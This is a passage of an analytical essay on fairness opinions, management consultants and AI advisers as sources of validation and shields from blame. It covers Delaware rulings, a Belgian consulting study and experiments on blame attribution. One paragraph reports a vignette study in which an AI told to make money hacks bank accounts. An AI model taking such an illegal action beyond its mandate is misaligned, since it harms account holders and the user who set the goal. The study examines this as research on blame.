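Liu cites the law professor Charles Elson among the critics who see fairness opinions as a "rubber stamp". These critics consider buying one a ritual because the bank has a financial interest in the deal, has no fixed standard of fairness to meet, and can choose assumptions that produce a range of values supporting the deal. The law review article *Fairness Opinions* (1992) attributes the practice to judges' belief that a company has a definite value and to rules that protect boards when they rely on experts. It concludes that courts and investors should give the opinions little weight.

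Banks almost never publish a letter calling a price unfair, but this is weaker evidence for critics than it looks, because a bank that dislikes an offer can tell the board privately. The board can then reject the offer or negotiate, and shareholders never see an unfavourable letter. Liu's appendix does reproduce one that judged a company's initial offer "unfair", followed by another that judged the revised offer "fair". Nobody can count the offers that failed in private, so the published letters can't show how often a bank's doubts made a difference.

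The studies of Cain and Shaffer are good evidence for the information view, but they mostly show that investors or researchers could learn from the valuations, which doesn't mean that directors used them. By the decision-theory test applied earlier to the factory survey, a valuation has no instrumental value to a board that would accept the offer whatever the bank found.

Envestnet's board seems to have used some of Morgan Stanley's work. It saw a valuation in April 2024, told the bank to press Bain for a higher price in June, and accepted Bain's final offer of $63.15 a share on 25 June. Morgan Stanley's valuations could have influenced these negotiations. Its fairness opinion arrived on 11 July, the day the board approved the merger agreement. That was too late to affect the price, though the board could still have refused to sign.

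The two views may therefore describe different products. The valuation informs the board, at least sometimes, and the letter gives the board a conclusion to show shareholders and judges. Supporters could reply that banks take more care over a valuation when they know they must sign a public letter based on it. The decline in bias after the Southern Peru case supports this reply, since the banks apparently responded to outside scrutiny.

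### The limits of protection in 2026

Delaware judges issued three rulings in 2026 on whether shareholders could sue the banks that advised on mergers. In each case the court had to assume the shareholders' factual claims were true and decide whether they could support a lawsuit, so none of the rulings establishes what the banks did.

Shareholders who sue a bank usually accuse it of helping directors to breach their duties. In 2015 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld such a claim against RBC, which had advised the ambulance company Rural/Metro on its sale. RBC gave the board a valuation that it wrongly described as using Wall Street analysts' consensus forecasts. While it was preparing its fairness opinion, RBC was also lobbying the buyer for a role in financing the purchase. The Supreme Court later made these claims harder to win in two cases against buyers. A defendant must actually know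 that the directors are breaching their duties and that its own conduct is improper, and must actively help them. Staying silent about a document it knows is misleading is not enough.

*Electric Last Mile Solutions, Inc. Stockholder Litigation*, decided by the Delaware Court of Chancery on 27 January 2026, concerned a company that had raised money on the stock market to merge with a private business. It merged with an electric van maker that went bankrupt a year later. The company's bank, Jefferies, earned about $19.3 million because the merger went through. Jefferies gave no formal fairness opinion, but it prepared presentations stating that the van factory had 400 workers and could build over 100,000 vehicles a year. The shareholders say the bank knew from an earlier job that only 16 full-time workers remained and that the factory could build only 50,000 to 70,000 vehicles a year.

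Like fairness opinions, the bank's contract said that the bank relied on information from others without checking it. The judge took this into account but let the claim proceed, because writing a misleading statement is different from failing to correct someone else's. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues object in *Chancery Dismisses Claims Financial Advisor Steered Deal to a Favored Bidder* that the judge did not consider whether a separate team at Jefferies had received the earlier information.

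A month later, the Delaware Court of Chancery decided *In re EngageSmart, Inc. Stockholder Litigation* (2026), which involved contrary advice. The private equity firm General Atlantic controlled about 60% of the votes at EngageSmart, a payments software company, and wanted to cash out part of its stake. General Atlantic's longtime adviser, Goldman Sachs, became EngageSmart's adviser. A committee of supposedly independent directors hired another bank, Evercore, to protect the other shareholders.

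Evercore repeatedly advised the committee to invite offers for the whole company. The committee asked General Atlantic for its opinion and sided with it when it rejected Evercore's wording. Another private equity firm, Vista, eventually took 65% of the company, and the public shareholders received $23 a share. General Atlantic kept a 35% stake. According to the complaint, it also received a $500 million dividend that the company had not disclosed to the public shareholders, and Goldman tipped off Vista to bid above $22 and kept Evercore out of meetings with bidders.

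The fee terms the committee chose may also have influenced the advice. Evercore had asked for a fee that it would still earn if EngageSmart stayed independent and spun off a subsidiary, but the committee refused. According to the complaint, Evercore then dropped its initial view that a spin-off might be better for the public shareholders. Evercore earned $24 million when the deal closed, and Goldman earned $36 million.

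The judge let the claim proceed against Goldman but not against Vista. Goldman argued that the committee had approved its appointment, and the judge replied that "disclosing conflicts does not eliminate their effect". He cited research suggesting that people who disclose a conflict may feel freer to act on it. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Applies Entire Fairness to Take-Private* (2026) explains that the shareholders' vote did not protect the directors, because the complaint plausibly alleged that shareholders did not know five important facts when they voted. The judge dismissed the claims against one committee member, who was accused only of carelessness.

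On 24 July, the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled for Envestnet's directors and their bank, Morgan Stanley, in a suit over the company's sale to Bain. Morgan Stanley had earned $30 million to $50 million from Bain in two years and expected to earn much more from its current work for Bain than from the Envestnet sale. Bain's offer was also lower than rival bids of $70 or more a share, but one rival had withdrawn and the other needed more time to arrange its financing. The court found that the bank had told the board about its conflicts, the board had told shareholders enough about them, and holders of 75.3% of the eligible shares had approved the sale. It also held that a price below the middle of the bank's valuation range could not by itself show bad faith.

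The fairness opinion contributed little to the directors' win in this case. They were independent, shareholders had approved the sale in an informed vote, and the company's charter already protected them from claims of carelessness. A fairness opinion is mainly evidence of care, so it helps least against claims of disloyalty or dishonesty, which directors can still face, and it cannot cure a board's conflict of interest.

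A company's charter can protect directors from paying damages for carelessness, but it doesn't protect the bank that advised them. If the directors were merely careless, shareholders may be able to recover damages only from the bank, and only if they can show that it knowingly took part in the directors' breach of duty. Hiring a bank can therefore shift some of the legal blame to it when its advice misleads the directors.

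Judges disagree on how easily shareholders should be able to sue a seller's bank. In *EngageSmart* the judge suggested that the strict test from cases about buyers might not suit a seller's bank, since a buyer bargains for itself while directors rely on their own bank to help them do their jobs. Weinstein and colleagues report that he returned to the idea in two later rulings, but that the judge in *Berger v. Fox* applied the strict test to Morgan Stanley without discussing the difference. Until the Delaware Supreme Court settles the question, a bank's risk may depend partly on which judge hears the case.

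## Management consultants: outside validation and measured results

A management consultant's report usually stays inside the company that paid for it, unlike a fairness opinion, which shareholders can read before they vote on a merger. Consulting firms rarely name their clients, and clients say little about why they hired them. Critics have long accused managers of paying consultants to endorse decisions already made, but there was little systematic evidence either way for rich countries. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) used Belgian tax records to measure what happened to companies after they hired consultants.

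### Why managers might hire consultants

One reason managers hire consultants may be to get an outsider's approval for their own plans. In *The World's Newest Profession* (2006), a history of the industry, McKenna writes that consultants sell legitimacy, knowledge or both, and that the balance changes over time. In his account, legitimacy mattered most in America in the 1930s and 1990s, while consultants in 1960s Europe supplied both as they introduced new ways of organising companies.

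In CFO's *Pass the buck* (2006), McKenna traces the American pattern to the financial reforms of the 1930s, after which directors used professional opinions to reduce their potential liability. By the 1990s, he says, consultants had become outsiders who "endorsed the 'internal' board's previous decisions". McKenna partly blames this demand for the collapse of companies such as the energy trader Enron in 2001, but Enron is not a clear-cut example. His chapter *Watchdogs, Lapdogs, or Retrievers?* notes that Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for the audit. That conflict of interest could explain lax auditing even if Enron's directors sincerely wanted advice. Directors may still have a legal motive for hiring consultants, like the one that made fairness opinions routine after the Trans Union ruling.

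Managers also need other people to cooperate. Pfeffer argues in *Managing With Power* that a decision changes nothing by itself and that the main difficulty is getting people to carry it out. A board or workforce that would distrust a proposal from management may accept it in a report from a well-known consultancy.

In *The Big Con*, Mazzucato and Collington (2023) make a broader attack, calling consulting a confidence trick in which consultancies appear more valuable than they are while their clients lose the ability to do the work themselves. Fortune (2026) repeated the charge in April. In *Conned*, a mostly favourable review of the book, Davies adds that politicians find it convenient to pass decisions to consultants because nobody then has to answer for those decisions. Critics mock consultants for repackaging employees' ideas, but Davies argues that this is useful when employees know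 how to solve a problem and senior managers won't listen to them.

A rival explanation is that consultants bring know-how the client lacks. Two trials that randomly assigned consultants to firms support it. Consultants raised productivity by 17% in Indian factories and by about 27% in small and medium-sized Mexican businesses, although the two studies measured it differently. The owner of a small business has few people to persuade, so most of the gain probably came from the advice itself. According to Smith, Dean Karlan, who worked on the Mexican trial, wondered why the consultants' own businesses weren't growing faster if they were so good at helping others grow.

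Some economists instead suspect that consultants help owners and managers take money from workers. If so, wages and labour's share (the part of a firm's income that goes to its employees) should fall after consultants arrive.

Scholars of consulting have been divided for decades. *Management consulting* (Mosonyi, Empson and Gond, 2019), a review of 219 articles, describes one tradition that regards consultants as experts and another that doubts both their knowledge and their effect.

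### The Belgian tax records

Belgian companies must report to the tax authority each year how much they sold to each Belgian business customer, above a small minimum. Bijnens and colleagues used these reports for 2002 to 2023 to identify which Belgian firms had paid any of ten large consultancies that specialise in strategy and management, and combined them with company accounts. They left out Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, which earn most of their money from audit and tax work. They also excluded financial companies and the public sector.

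Of about 287,000 firms, 918 bought services from the ten consultancies. The median client had about 90 employees, compared with two or three at other firms. Very profitable and very unprofitable firms were more likely to hire consultants than those in between. More than 70% of engagements ended within a year.

The researchers count a consulting event when a firm spends at least €50,000 on the ten consultancies in a year and at least three times its average for the previous three years. For example, a firm that had been spending €100,000 a year would have to spend €300,000 to qualify. The researchers used each firm's first event. Of the 313 firms that had one, they kept the 296 they could follow from four years before the event to four years after it. In the year of the event, these firms increased their spending on consultants by about €640,000 on average, or 3% of payroll.

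Clients tended to be growing before they hired consultants, so comparing them with ordinary firms would be misleading. The researchers used a method called synthetic difference-in-differences. They took firms in the same broad sector that had never bought from the ten consultancies, and gave some more weight than others so that the group's average followed the same trend as the clients' before the hiring. The estimated effect is the gap that opens between the two groups afterwards. If output per worker rose by 9% at the clients and 5% in the comparison group, for instance, the effect would be about 4%.

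### What changed after the consultants came

The table gives the average effect over the five years starting with the event. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Outcome | Average effect | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +3.6% | 0.1% to 7.1% |
| Revenue per worker | +5.8% | 1.1% to 10.5% |
| Total factor productivity | +0.6% | −1.9% to 3.1% |
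| Average wage | +2.7% | 1.5% to 3.9% |
| Employment | −2.4% | −6.9% to 2.1% |
| Revenue | +1.3% | −5.8% to 8.4% |
| Labour's share of revenue | −0.6 points | −1.8 to 0.6 points |
| Profit margin | −0.7 points | −1.7 to 0.3 points |

The wage increase is the most certain of these results. The 3.6% rise in labour productivity, measured as value added per worker, is only just statistically significant. Total factor productivity, which measures how much a firm produces from all its inputs together, hardly changed on average. Most engagements were short, but the gains in labour productivity grew over the five years, which suggests that clients had changed how they worked.

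Wages did not fall measurably as a share of revenue or value added, and profit margins did not rise. This is good evidence against the idea that consultants typically move money from workers to owners. The results are less informative about individual workers, because dismissals rose slightly and some of the wage increase may reflect a change in who worked there. They also provide little information about executives, whom large Belgian firms often pay through separate management companies. Higher executive pay might appear in the accounts as purchased services, which did increase, though that category includes much else.

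Firms that started out less productive gained more. This fits the know-how explanation, since they had more to learn. But a badly run firm may also have more good ideas that nobody has managed to get approved.

### What economists and consultants believed

In June and July 2025, before publishing their results, Bijnens and colleagues surveyed 70 academics who study management or productivity and 37 current or former consultants. One statement in the survey was that consultants usually "mainly help implement tough decisions" by reducing resistance and lending legitimacy to choices managers already wanted to make. The survey also included statements for the other two explanations.

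| Statement about consultants | Academics who agreed | Consultants who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| They mainly help carry out choices managers wanted anyway | 64% | 52% |
| They improve productivity and help firms grow | 51% | 79% |
| They usually cut costs and shift money from workers to managers and shareholders | 45% | 10% |

About half the consultants agreed with the first statement, which is surprising because it is unflattering to their work. But the sample was small. Some people did not finish the survey, and the percentages appear to come from about 56 academics and 29 consultants, so 52% would be 15 consultants. The researchers recruited the consultants through Princeton's alumni network and their own contacts, and only about a fifth of the people they approached replied.

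The respondents gave opinions about consultants in general, so their answers are not direct evidence of why any particular firm hired one. The three figures for academics add up to 160%, so many academics must have agreed with more than one explanation.

Consultants were much too optimistic about the study's results. On average they expected revenue to rise by 15%, compared with the 1.3% in the table. The academics expected 4.6%.

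### How approval alone could raise productivity

Evidence that firms become more productive after hiring consultants does not rule out that managers hire them for validation, because, as Bijnens and colleagues point out, validation may itself affect what a firm does. Outside approval can let managers make changes they otherwise could not have made, or make them with less conflict.

In an invented example, a company runs two half-empty warehouses. Its chief executive wants to merge them, which would save €400,000 a year, but the board fears a strike and has refused twice. The company pays consultants €600,000 for a report that recommends the merger. The board gives way, the union accepts a deal, and the savings cover the fee in 18 months. The consultants told the chief executive nothing new, but in the tax records this company would look the same as one whose consultants had thought of the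 merger themselves.

Unlike the adopted but unused incentive plans that Westphal and Zajac studied, the report in this example led the company to act. It also complicates the test of whether any answer could have changed the principal's choice. The report had no instrumental value to the chief executive, who had already decided, but it changed the board's decision.

Outside approval is beneficial only if the plan is good. Consultants who approve whatever managers propose would help bad plans get adopted as easily as good ones. If approval explains the Belgian gains, either the consultants rejected some bad plans or the managers' plans were mostly sound.

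### What the study cannot rule out

In a more cynical version of the validation claim, managers would have gone ahead without the consultants, and the report only gave them cover. If so, the report itself had no effect on productivity. The Belgian results don't refute this version either, because managers choose when to hire consultants. A new chief executive might arrive with a plan to reorganise the company and hire consultants to endorse it. If the reorganisation then raised productivity, the study would count the gain as an effect of consulting. The comparison firms had similar histories but may not have been planning similar changes.

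Bijnens and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may partly reflect which firms hire consultants and when. Their method forces the comparison group's earlier trend to match the clients', so they cannot use the common check of whether the two trends were already similar. When they left some earlier years out of the matching, some measures showed signs that clients were diverging before the consultants came. They had no data on whether the chief executive had changed. They also followed only firms that lasted four more years, which could hide some failures, though a rougher check found that clients were more likely to survive than other firms.

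In July 2025 Bijnens and colleagues described their results as "validating" the view that consultants raise productivity. By August they called them only "more consistent with" that view, which is a fairer description.

The results may not apply to governments, which are the subject of much of Mazzucato and Collington's criticism. Such a study would have excluded PwC's review of Robodebt, for example, both because the client was a government department and because PwC was one of the four firms left out.

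Clients' opinions don't settle the matter. Source Global Research, a company that researches the consulting market, responded to the study in *Is Belgian VAT the unlikely key to unlocking the value of consulting?* The company reports that 93% of clients said a specific project had brought lasting positive change, but only about half said that consultants create at least twice as much value as they charge. It adds that a client's opinion may depend on personal gains such as "internal kudos". A manager could be satisfied because the consultants helped get a plan approved.

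### Separating advice from approval

Bijnens and colleagues suggest studying firms that consultancies turned away for reasons unrelated to the firms' prospects. Half the consultants in their survey said they declined clients because of conflicts of interest, such as already working for a competitor. A refused firm may have had the same plans as an accepted one, so comparing the two would remove much of the selection problem. But nobody keeps systematic records of refusals, and a refused firm can hire another consultancy. The comparison would also not separate the effect of the consultants' advice from the effect of their approval.

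Distel, Schubert and Sofka (2026), in *Rare Wisdom or Hot Air*, use data on 99,927 firms to examine whether companies benefit from hiring former consultants as managers. These managers still have a consultant's know-how but can no longer offer an outsider's approval, so a benefit from hiring them would support the know-how explanation. A lack of benefit would be harder to interpret, because skills learned across many clients may not suit one particular firm.

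A randomised trial could separate the two effects more directly. Researchers would divide firms that wanted consultants into three groups. The first would get no consultants. In the second, the consultants would report to the chief executive, who could act on the report but not show or mention it to anyone. In the third, the chief executive could show it to the board, staff and unions. If productivity rose by 1% with a secret report and 4% with an open one, compared with no consultants, advice would account for one percentage point and openness for the other three.

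Some of those three points might still come from know-how, since employees who read a good report can learn from it. To check this, the researchers could ask each chief executive to write down a plan before the consultants arrived. If an open report only repeated the plan and the firm still did better, the consultants' approval would be the more likely cause. Employees would probably notice consultants in the building, so the secret reports would not stay entirely secret. The researchers would also probably have to pay the fees themselves, because few chief executives would spend €600,000 on a report they might not be allowed to show their board.

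## Experiments on blame when the adviser is an AI

A chief executive who wants outside approval for a plan can ask an AI system instead of a consultancy. The AI costs far less, but nobody can sack it or call it before a parliamentary committee, so people may blame it less if the plan fails. Researchers have recently begun to test this, and several experiments varied the advice a decision-maker received, which the delegation experiments rarely did.

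### Paying to punish selfish choices

In most research on blame and AI, people judge invented cases at no cost to themselves. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, instead ran a three-stage experiment with real decisions, in which people could spend their own money on punishment.

The researchers first recruited 51 people to write advice on choosing between two options. The selfish option, A, gave the decision-maker 100 points (worth £4) and a charity nothing. The more generous option, B, gave the decision-maker 60 points and the charity 40. Each adviser wrote one text recommending A and another recommending B, and could earn a £2 bonus if a decision-maker followed the advice. The researchers gave comparable instructions to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model.

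Sixty other people then chose between the options. Some first read advice from a human or from the AI, and others read none. They knew that strangers would see their choice and could take points away from them.

In the main stage, a representative sample of 633 Americans judged the decision-makers. These evaluators learned what each decision-maker had chosen, which option the advice had recommended, and whether a human or an AI had written it, but they did not see the text. Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every one spent. Every evaluator judged all ten combinations of choice and advice. The researchers then picked 10% of the evaluators at random and carried out one punishment from each.

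Evaluators spent 5.27 points on average to punish a selfish choice and 1.96 to punish a generous one. The table shows how advice changed the punishment of selfish choices.

| Advice before the selfish choice | Points spent on punishment |
|---|---|
| None | 5.41 |
| Selfish, from a human | 4.35 |
| Selfish, from the AI | 4.33 |
| Generous, from a human | 6.21 |
| Generous, from the AI | 6.03 |

Selfish advice from either source reduced the punishment by 1.07 points (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.35), or about 20%. Generous advice that the decision-maker ignored increased it by 0.71 points (0.43 to 0.98), or 13%. Both effects are reliable but small, at about 0.18 and 0.12 of a standard deviation. A decision-maker who chose the selfish option gained £1.60, then lost about 65p to punishment without advice, 52p after selfish advice and 73p after generous advice.

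Selfish advice from an AI gave at least two-thirds as much protection as selfish advice from a human, and probably about the same. The gap between the two was 0.02 points, and the data rule out a gap of more than about a third of a point in either direction. Leib and colleagues had expected a human adviser to give more protection, because people think of an AI as having no intentions of its own.

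The evaluators also divided responsibility between decision-maker and adviser, on a scale from 0 (all the decision-maker's) to 100 (all the adviser's). When a selfish decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the evaluators gave a human adviser 37.8 and the AI 35.7. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers had not planned this analysis.

The gap in responsibility may be too small to have affected the punishments, which would explain why they were equal. Evaluators gave a human adviser about 22 points less responsibility when the selfish decision-maker had ignored the advice than when they had followed it, and spent about 1.9 points more on punishment. At that rate, a 2-point gap in responsibility would change the punishment by less than 0.2 points, which the experiment could not reliably have detected. Leib and colleagues also suggest that evaluators may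 not have wanted to pay for extra punishment, or may have thought less about the adviser because they could punish only the decision-maker.

Evaluators punished people slightly more for ignoring advice, even when the advice was bad. They spent 2.24 points punishing people who were generous despite a human's selfish advice, compared with 1.92 points when generous people had received no advice.

These results probably overstate how much advice would protect a minister or a board from blame. The researchers assigned the advice, so evaluators had no reason to suspect anyone of seeking out an opinion that suited them. The choice was also plainly selfish from the start, whereas a principal usually worries about a reasonable-looking plan that later fails. The comparison between AI and human advisers may also be out of date. Evaluators read that the AI produced text by predicting the next word, much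 like smartphone suggestions, and people may now think AI advisers are more capable than that.

### Managers who want someone to blame

Principals choose advisers according to how much protection from blame they expect, and they may expect less from an AI than it would provide. Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch (2023), in *Managerial advice-taking*, tested this with 143 managers from German-speaking countries, all of whom had a budget and at least one employee. Each manager imagined running a business that made walking aids and had to forecast the next year's sales. Either a marketing expert or a forecasting AI recommended a figure, which the manager could adjust.

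The recommended figure was deliberately poor. It combined 70% of the previous year's sales with 30% of the previous year's forecast, a method that lags behind growing sales. If the forecast had been 190,000 and sales were 200,000, the method would predict 197,000 for the next year, even with sales rising by 5% a year. The managers earned slightly more money for accurate forecasts.

Managers whose forecast was more than 10% out had to write a justification of at least 200 characters to the board. In some groups the adviser was "blamable", meaning that managers who left the recommended figure unchanged did not have to justify it, however wrong it was. This gave them a reason to accept a forecast they could see was bad.

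Managers adjusted the marketing expert's forecast by 5.05% on average when they could not blame the expert, and by only 2.76% when they could. Their average forecasting error rose from 17.0% to 18.4%. They adjusted the AI's forecast by 5.18% when they could not blame the AI and by 5.99% when they could, and their error stayed at 17.0%. Aschauer and colleagues conclude that managers would rather share responsibility with a human, probably because they expect their superiors to accept a human scapegoat more readily. Managers who were more comfortable dealing with an AI were more willing to use it as an excuse.

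The evidence for this is suggestive at best. The researchers excluded 82 of the original 225 managers for failing comprehension questions, which left only 23 in the group with a human adviser they could blame. The difference between human and AI advisers narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for significance (p = 0.059). The finding about managers at ease with AI also missed it (p = 0.071). The threatened penalty, having to write 200 characters, was mild compared with losing a job.

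The experiment's rules excused managers who followed the AI as fully as those who followed the expert, so a purely calculating manager would have used either. Managers also felt less responsible with a blamable adviser of either kind. If the difference in their behaviour is real, they may have been applying a habit from working life without thinking about the experiment's rules.

Unlike Aschauer's managers, the 806 participants in *Choosing between human and algorithmic advisors* (2023) could choose between a human and an algorithm for medical or financial advice. They considered the human more responsible, which influenced their preference for a human. Making it harder to offload responsibility changed how responsible they considered the human, but not how responsible they considered the algorithm. This suggests that people want a human adviser partly to share the consequences, and that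 they hardly expect an algorithm to do so.

Managers may also feel more exposed when they act on an algorithm's recommendation. *Me and the Other. Why we can't blame the algorithm?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, describes three experiments with more than 400 managers, who had to decide whether to use sensitive personal information about job candidates. They took more responsibility for possible ethical violations when an algorithm made the recommendation than when the human resources department did.

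If Leib's evaluators are typical, these managers are too pessimistic, since an AI's advice protects people from blame about as well as a human's. For now, though, a principal who mainly wants that protection will probably still prefer a human consultant.

### Mistakes made by people and AI together

An organisation often can't tell whether a mistake came from its staff or from the AI they work with. Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, studied such cases in four experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank loan team made up of one person and either a human colleague or an AI. An audit had found the team responsible for an error, such as discriminating against applicants, but had not identified which member caused it. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a 100-point scale.

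Participants assigned the human 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the teammate was an AI. In one experiment, the human's share of responsibility for a minor filing error was 65 with an AI and 54 with a colleague. The results were similar when the team had falsified clients' financial information. They also held when participants imagined being the employee, although people usually try to shift blame away from themselves.

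Nyilasy and colleagues attribute this to autonomy. Participants thought the AI was less free than a human colleague to decide for itself, and this accounted for about 44% of the effect in the experiment that measured it. They also thought the AI had less of a mind, but this did not explain the difference in responsibility. The evidence for autonomy is weaker than the main result because participants rated autonomy and responsibility on similar sliders between the same two team members, so some of the link may come from answering both in the same way. The researchers did not register their plans in advance, and all four experiments involved the same kind of bank.

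The results show that an AI protects an employee from blame less than a colleague does, but they don't show that it gives no protection. Participants still assigned the AI between about 35% and 52% of the responsibility. They did not judge an employee who had made the error alone, so there is no measure of the blame an employee would receive without a teammate.

How much people blame an AI depends on what it did. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) wrote stories in which a user asks an AI to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They varied who had chosen the goal and the method, and just over 50 people read each version. Participants scored the user and the AI on separate 100-point scales, so the two scores need not add up to 100.

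| Who chose what | Blame on the user | Blame on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the method | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the method | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

Participants blamed the AI more when it chose the illegal method, but choosing the goal as well did not increase the blame further. They still judged humans more harshly than AI systems in the same position. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking, participants considered the human the main cause whether or not the AI had specified the method.

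A principal who takes advice usually sets the goal and makes the final choice of method, which is closest to the first row. An AI that only recommends a plan may therefore receive little blame, and less than one that carries out a task on its own. The comparison is loose, because the AI in the story did the hacking itself. Carro and Lagnado also found that participants saw the user as less of a cause when the company that developed the AI was mentioned. Blaming the company might therefore protect a principal better than blaming the software.

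### Overruling an AI

Medical malpractice is a clearer test of what happens to someone who rejects an AI's advice, because a lawsuit depends on whether the doctor acted reasonably. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 people acting as jurors. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. The share fell to 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, but rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

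The increase of almost 19 points is much larger than the 6-point reduction, and the reduction could be due to chance if the groups were of similar size. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks many people assume that AI is always right. When the AI had also found nothing, telling participants how often it missed abnormalities cut support for the patient from a half to a third, which made agreeing with the AI a much better defence.

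A radiologist can reduce the blame for overruling an AI by showing independent judgement. In Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of mock jurors found against a radiologist who had read the scan once and disagreed with the AI, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. The lower figure is close to that for a radiologist without AI in the Brown experiment, although the participants were different. Ministers or boards could similarly record their own view before asking for advice, then explain why they kept to it.

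The AI in the stroke case was right. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) used a case in which the best treatment was less obvious. A doctor gave a cancer patient either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one, and the patient came to harm. The hospital's AI had recommended either that dose or the other one. The 2,808 participants included German doctors, because German courts rely on medical experts instead of juries. All participants rated how reasonable the decision was from 1 to 7.

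| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Unusual dose, AI agreed | Unusual dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,202 American adults | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| 248 German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| 1,358 German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The article prints one of the doctors' ratings as 60.07, evidently a slip for 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants thought it more reasonable to accept the AI's advice than to reject it when the AI recommended the standard dose, but saw little difference when it recommended an unusual one. This is because a doctor who rejects advice to give an unusual dose can defend the decision by pointing to standard practice.

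Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates the effect of the AI's agreement from the effect of the dose. Among Americans, the AI's agreement raised the rating by 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. Among German doctors, it raised the rating significantly only when the dose was unusual, and among the German public, only when the dose was standard. An AI's support therefore improves how a decision-maker is judged, but how much depends on the audience and on what other justification the decision-maker has. Every version of the story included an AI, so the study can't show whether its agreement reduced blame or its disagreement added to it.

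### How much a shield is worth

Leib's experiment and the stroke case both suggest that advice protects a principal who follows it and harms one who defies it. Whether advice is worth seeking therefore depends on how likely the adviser is to object. The following illustration uses invented numbers.

Suppose a minister has decided to go ahead with a plan whatever anyone says. The plan will fail with probability p, and a failure would bring blame B. An adviser's public agreement reduces that blame by a share s, while a public objection increases it by a share d. The adviser objects with probability q.

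Without advice, the expected blame is pB. With advice, it is pB(1 − s) if the adviser agrees and pB(1 + d) if the adviser objects. Weighting these by how likely each answer is, and subtracting the result from pB, gives the value of the shield:

value = pB[(1 − q)s − qd]

Suppose that p = 0.2, B = 100, s = 0.3 and d = 0.2. The expected blame without advice is 20 points. If the adviser objects one time in ten, asking for advice reduces expected blame by 20 × (0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2) = 5 points. If the adviser objects seven times in ten, the reduction is 20 × (0.3 × 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.2) = −1 point, so asking increases expected blame and the minister would do better not to ask.

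| Chance that the adviser objects (q) | Value of the shield |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.7 | −1 |
| 0.9 | −3 |

The value reaches zero when q = s ÷ (s + d), which is 0.6 here. The chance of failure and the amount of blame affect the size of the value but not this threshold.

The experiments give a rough idea of realistic thresholds. In Leib's experiment, s was about 0.20 and d about 0.13, which again gives a threshold of 0.6. The jurors in the stroke case were much harsher on defiance, and their verdicts imply that s was about 0.11 and d about 0.34. At those values, the AI would bring more blame than protection if it objected more than about a quarter of the time. Telling jurors how often the AI missed abnormalities would raise the threshold to about 0.55, even if the penalty for overruling it stayed the same. These figures come from a small charity game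 and a single lawsuit, so they may be far off for a government.

The formula assumes that:

- the public learns what the adviser said, and doesn't know that the minister would have gone ahead anyway;
- the advice costs nothing and attracts no blame unless the plan fails;
- the plan is equally likely to fail whether the adviser agrees or objects.

The last assumption implies that the adviser knows nothing useful. A good adviser objects more often to plans that are going to fail. Suppose the adviser objects to 40% of plans, and plans fail 35% of the time after an objection but 10% of the time after agreement. The overall chance of failure is still 20%. Consulting an adviser who knew nothing would reduce the minister's expected blame by 2 points. Consulting this one raises it by 1 point, since 100 × (0.6 × 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.35 × 0.2) = −1. The good adviser mostly approves plans that succeed,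 where the minister doesn't need protection, and objects to most of the plans that fail. A minister who wants only protection from blame therefore has reason to avoid a good adviser.

Secrecy makes the shield more valuable. If the minister can publish favourable advice and hide objections, the last term disappears and the shield's value can't fall below zero. With the original numbers and q = 0.7, it would be worth 1.8 points instead of −1. But hiding an objection can backfire if it comes out, as it did for the officials behind Robodebt. If concealment raised blame for a failure by 80%, compared with 20% for open defiance, hiding the objection would be better for the minister only if the chance of discovery was below one in four. The public may also learn to discount favourable advice from a minister who never publishes any other kind, which would reduce s.

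AI makes it easier to select favourable advice, because a principal can repeat the question or ask another system until one agrees. If each answer independently had a 70% chance of being an objection, the chance of getting at least one favourable answer in five attempts would be 83%. Answers to the same question are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure would be lower. Saved conversations could also reveal the earlier answers.

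Useful information is far more valuable if the minister is willing to change the plan. Dropping the plan after an objection avoids all the expected blame but gives up whatever the plan would have achieved. Even a minister who ignores the content of the advice may react to its effect on blame. If the plan is worth 22 points of credit to the minister and the expected blame without advice is 20, the plan is worth pursuing. A public objection raises the expected blame to 24, and the minister drops the plan. An endorsement can have the opposite effect, like the consultant's report in the factory example.

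## AI systems given a seat in government: the United Arab Emirates and Albania

Two governments have given an AI system a formal position in the cabinet. The United Arab Emirates announced in June 2025 that one would become an advisory member of its Cabinet, and three months later Albania named one a minister. Both governments insist that people still make the decisions. Participants in the experiments on AI and blame knew what the AI had advised, but outsiders have almost no information about what these two systems advise.

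### An advisory member of the Emirati Cabinet

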